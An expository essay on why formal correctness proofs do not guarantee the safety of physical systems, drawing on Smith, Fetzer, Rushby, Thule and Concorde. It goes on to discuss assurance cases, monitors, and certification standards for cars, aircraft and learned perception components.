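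Suppose the controller's designers measure distance from the front bumper, and the perception team measures it from the camera, 2 m further back. Each team's contract is true as that team understands it, and the proof succeeds because both contracts use the same word. But an estimate of 28 m means 26 m from the bumper. The car needs 25 m to stop, but in the worst case it starts braking with little more than 23 m left and hits the obstacle at nearly 6 m/s (20 km/h). NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a similar mismatch, when one program reported thruster impulses in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton seconds. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the interface of a learned component specify units, coordinate systems and the period for which an output is valid, as well as its format.

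Engineers can draw the boundary of the machine elsewhere, but they still need a linking statement. If the machine includes perception, its boundary is at the camera lens, and the domain knowledge must connect patterns of light with obstacles, which nobody can write down. The link is easier to state for radar, because an echo that returns after t seconds comes from an object ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. Engineers can rely on this law, but it doesn't establish that the object is in the car's way rather than a bridge overhead.

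### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland mistook its own signals, reflected from the rising moon, for a large number of approaching Soviet missiles. The people assessing the threat did not believe the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

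Brian Cantwell Smith starts from the fact that a program works with a model of the world, which has to leave most of the world out. Engineers write both the program and its specification in terms of that model. A correctness proof shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification, so it relates two descriptions. Smith wanted to call this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. The proof doesn't cover the relation between the model and the world, and Smith held that no theory of that relation existed. If someone had written a specification for the Thule system, it would probably have used the designers' model, which had no moon in it, and the proof could still have succeeded.

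Smith also showed how easily a specification can miss what people want. Suppose a program must split a number C into two factors, A and B, and the specification requires only that A × B = C. For C = 14, a program that answers 1 and 14 meets the specification. If the engineer adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can answer −1 and −14. Smith still thought it useful to attempt correctness proofs, because people have to state their model explicitly and often discover mistakes in the process.

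Smith was right that a proof does not cover the relation between model and world, but engineers can learn a good deal about that relation without a general theory of it. They can measure how quickly the brakes slow the car on dry tarmac, and the derivation shows that this is one of the few numbers they have to measure. A factor missing from the derivation is a harder problem. The Thule system relied on an assumption like "an echo of this kind comes from a missile". If its designers had been required to write that down, a reviewer might have pointed out that the moon also returns echoes, but no method guarantees that someone will notice such an omission.

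### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that people can prove theorems about algorithms because they are logical structures, but a program running on a computer is a physical process that people can learn about only from experience. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance".

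Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, protested in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that their field promised absolute guarantees. Fetzer replied that Hoare, who introduced the triples, had promised one. In 1969 Hoare had written that people could in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text, by deduction alone. The mathematician Richard Dudley later pointed out that the version quoted in the debate omitted Hoare's words "in any given environment". Those words don't settle whether Hoare promised an absolute guarantee, since "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

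Other critics conceded more to Fetzer. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise reports a reply by William Bevier and two colleagues, who wanted verification to give highly accurate predictions rather than mathematical certainty. They modelled computers down to the logic gates, and a physical gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that they considered the difference unimportant. They argued that anyone who rejects such models would have to reject physical science too.

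Barwise agreed that this is how all applied mathematics works. People prove a theorem about a model, and the theorem is informative about the real thing to the extent that the model fits. He called confusing the model with the real thing the Fallacy of Identification. He thought models of computers fit better than most, but models of a computer's surroundings and its users fit much worse. He wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and desires.

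Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, holds that Fetzer's argument refutes only people who want to give up testing. The developers of the verified kernel seL4 still test the code whose correctness the proof assumes, configurations the proof doesn't cover, and speed. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended. But Paulson warns that a computer is harder to judge by testing than a car. A driver who has driven a car on ordinary roads can guess how it will climb a steep hill, whereas software can be like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

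Fetzer's gap seems to matter less in practice than Smith's. The bugs that remained in verified software were mostly at the edges of the proofs. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) reviewed aircraft software and found that essentially all failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. At that time, no passenger aircraft had crashed because of a software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down. The code worked as its designers had specified, but it relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and that sensor was wrong.

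Leveson, who had signed the letter against Fetzer, later took a position close to Smith's. A blog post by egdaylight quotes Leveson as writing that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

### When the world is a simulator

Engineers could run the braking car's 30,000 test approaches in a simulator, which is far cheaper than driving them. Smith objected in 1985 that a simulator is itself a model, so simulation tests a program only against a model. The simulator uses formulas for light and surfaces to calculate the camera's images. If it never produces a low sun on a wet road, the perception network can pass every test without processing such an image.

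In ScenicProver, Vin and colleagues model everything outside the system as a function that takes the current state of the surroundings and the system's output and returns the next state of the surroundings. They assume only that they can run this function, so it can be a simulator of any complexity. Their probability bounds therefore apply to the simulator.

A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let q be the probability of failure in the simulator, and let δ be the largest difference, over all possible events, between an event's probability in the simulator and in the world. The probability of failure in the world is then at most

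q + δ.

For Vin and colleagues' drone, q was at most 0.19%. If δ is 1%, the bound is 1.19%, and more simulation cannot bring it below 1%. Like the union bound, the sum is pessimistic, because the simulator's errors may make no difference to the drone. But engineers need evidence from outside the simulator to find out whether they do.

Engineers can check a simulator's accuracy by repeating simulated tests on a track, as Daniel Fremont and colleagues did with a self-driving car in 2020. About six in ten of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than nine in ten of the safe ones were also safe there. A simulator this accurate is useful for choosing which tests to run on the track, but it can't support a claim that the car fails once in 10,000 approaches.

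Zheng and colleagues describe a "symbolic–physical gap" that persists outside the simulator. A system can lose information when it turns sensor readings into concepts such as "pedestrian", and again when it turns its decisions into movement. They note that in an open world, the link between observations and concepts is often incomplete. For example, the designers may never have decided whether a person on an electric scooter counts as a pedestrian.

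### Arguing for what nobody can prove

Engineers handle these doubts with an assurance case, an argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Rushby divides it into claims, evidence, and the argument that connects them. An assurance case for the braking car might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The component contracts imply that the car stops in time | A proof checked by computer |
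| "Distance" means the gap in front of the bumper in every contract | A review of the documents and a tape measure |
| Full braking on a dry road takes off at least 8 m/s every second | Tests on a track |
| The estimate is 28 m or less whenever the obstacle is within 27 m | 30,000 test approaches |
| The test approaches resemble those in real traffic | Traffic records and expert judgement |

The proof supports only the first claim and doesn't make the last one more certain. ScenicProver can generate an assurance case, but people still have to judge its assumptions.

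An assurance case can also be bad. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless. Many industries therefore rely on standards that prescribe the evidence, but Rushby points out that the argument behind a standard is usually unstated. For the most critical airliner software, the DO-178B guidelines require engineers to write tests that are based on the requirements and thoroughly exercise the decisions in the code. Besides checking the code against its requirements, these tests expose requirements that are too vague and code that no requirement accounts for. An engineer who replaced the tests with a proof that the code meets its requirements could lose both of those extra benefits without noticing.

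Tim Kelly of the University of York developed a modular form of the assurance case. Each module lists the claims it supports and the claims it needs from other modules, much as a contract lists guarantees and assumptions. The brake supplier's module could support the claim about braking on a dry road, and the carmaker's module could use that claim without repeating the evidence. The carmaker would still have to check that "dry" means the same in both modules.

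Rushby also explains a way to put a number on the doubt that remains after a proof. Call software perfect if it will never fail dangerously, however long people use it. The standard for perfection is what the requirements should have been, so a proof can make perfection more probable but can't establish it. If the software is imperfect with probability p, and imperfect software fails with probability f each time someone calls on it, the probability of failure is at most

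p × f.

Suppose engineers estimate a 1% chance (p) that a proved controller is imperfect because its specification is wrong, and tests show that even then it would fail at most once in 1,000 uses (f). Multiplying p by f gives a bound of one failure in 100,000 uses. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, which sets p to 1, and rely on tests to show that f is small. Airliner certification in effect sets f to 1 and relies on a small p. Rushby doubted that the certification guidelines make p as small as one in a billion. He thought one in 10,000 was plausible, with tests of the complete aircraft providing the rest of the assurance.

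This approach also helps with backups. Engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two detectors, because both may fail on the same hard inputs. But whether a monitor is perfect doesn't depend on the input, so they can multiply the main system's failure rate by the chance that its monitor is imperfect. If the main system fails once in 1,000 uses and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the two together fail at most once in 100,000 uses. The monitor can be very simple, which makes perfection more credible. But even a very simple monitor for the car can't be perfect if it relies on the same false estimate as the controller.

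### Why aviation authorities approve whole aircraft

An airliner contains thousands of components that suppliers also sell for other aircraft, so approving each one only once would save much work. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) uses Concorde's tyres to explain why authorities don't do this. A contract for the tyres would cover the weight they carry, the speed and length of the take-off run, and the heat they give off after the wheels retract. In July 2000 a tyre burst during take-off, its debris ruptured a fuel tank in the wing, and the aircraft crashed. No list of a tyre's inputs and outputs would include the fuel tank. The same tyre might be harmless on an aircraft with its tanks elsewhere, but engineers can find out only by examining the tyre and the aircraft together.

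Rushby concluded that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible. In the slides *Compositional Certification*, Rushby notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. But examining the whole aircraft does not guarantee safety. During one take-off, false signals that the engines' thrust reversers had unlatched made an aircraft retract its slats, which are surfaces at the front of the wing that add lift.

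Software is more promising than tyres because engineers can control how programs affect one another. Partitioning, which seL4 provided on the test helicopter, stops a failed program from overwriting another program's memory or using up that program's processor time. The failed program can then harm the others only by sending them bad data or doing its job badly, and contracts can cover both.

The contracts must also cover failures. A thrust reverser may use data from the engine controller, but it must do something safe if the data stop or become corrupt. Rushby therefore gives each component several guarantees, with level 0 for normal operation and higher levels for increasingly serious failures. If a component's faults are at level 2, and its neighbours deliver their level 2 guarantees or better, it must deliver its level 2 guarantee or better. This prevents one component's failure from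 causing a worse failure in the next. Rushby also advises against letting any component wait for another, because a program that waits for an acknowledgement will hang if the receiver has failed.

The DO-297 guidelines apply a limited form of this idea to computers that several aircraft functions share. They allow authorities to accept the platform and its applications in steps. Developers have to show that the partitions keep the functions separate, and that each function works both alone and with everything else on the fully loaded platform. An FAA circular, AC 20-148, lets a supplier of reusable software, such as an operating system, carry its evidence from one certification to the next. But neither document gives a component an approval that is valid in every aircraft.

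### Components tested against assumed surroundings

Suppliers design many car components before they know which car will use them. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car and the car's requirements for the component, then develops and checks the component on that basis. A radar supplier might assume that the bumper in front of the radar lets nearly all of the signal through. The carmaker must check every assumption against the actual car. If metallic paint on the bumper blocks part of the signal, the carmaker must change the paint or show that the weaker signal is still good enough.

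The rules for learned components are more recent. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, appeared in December 2024 as a specification that may later become a full standard. In 2025, SAE and EUROCAE were still drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for comment in November 2025. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that developers freeze before use from AI that continues to learn. If a network is frozen, evidence gathered before deployment at least still applies to the network in the vehicle.

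### Reusing the evidence

Suppose a carmaker has tested its perception network in a saloon and wants to use it in a delivery van. It can reuse the test results only for the same version of the network with the same camera, since a retrained network is a new component. The van also has to satisfy every assumption in the perception contract. If the camera sits a metre higher than in the tests, the maker has to lower it or test again. The van's computer must keep other programs from delaying the network's reports. Someone also has to examine the whole van for dangers that the saloon didn't have, such as cargo that slides forward when the van brakes hard. The engineers of Ariane 5 skipped a check of this kind when they reused a unit that had worked on Ariane 4 without comparing its assumptions with the new flight path.

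The saloon's error rates carry over to the van only if the maker knows them separately for each condition, such as daylight and darkness. A single average for the saloon can't be relied on for vans that make most of their deliveries before dawn.

The proof about the controller is the easiest evidence to reuse, because it holds for any threshold. The maker still has to measure how well a fully loaded van brakes and recalculate the threshold, as it would for a wet road.
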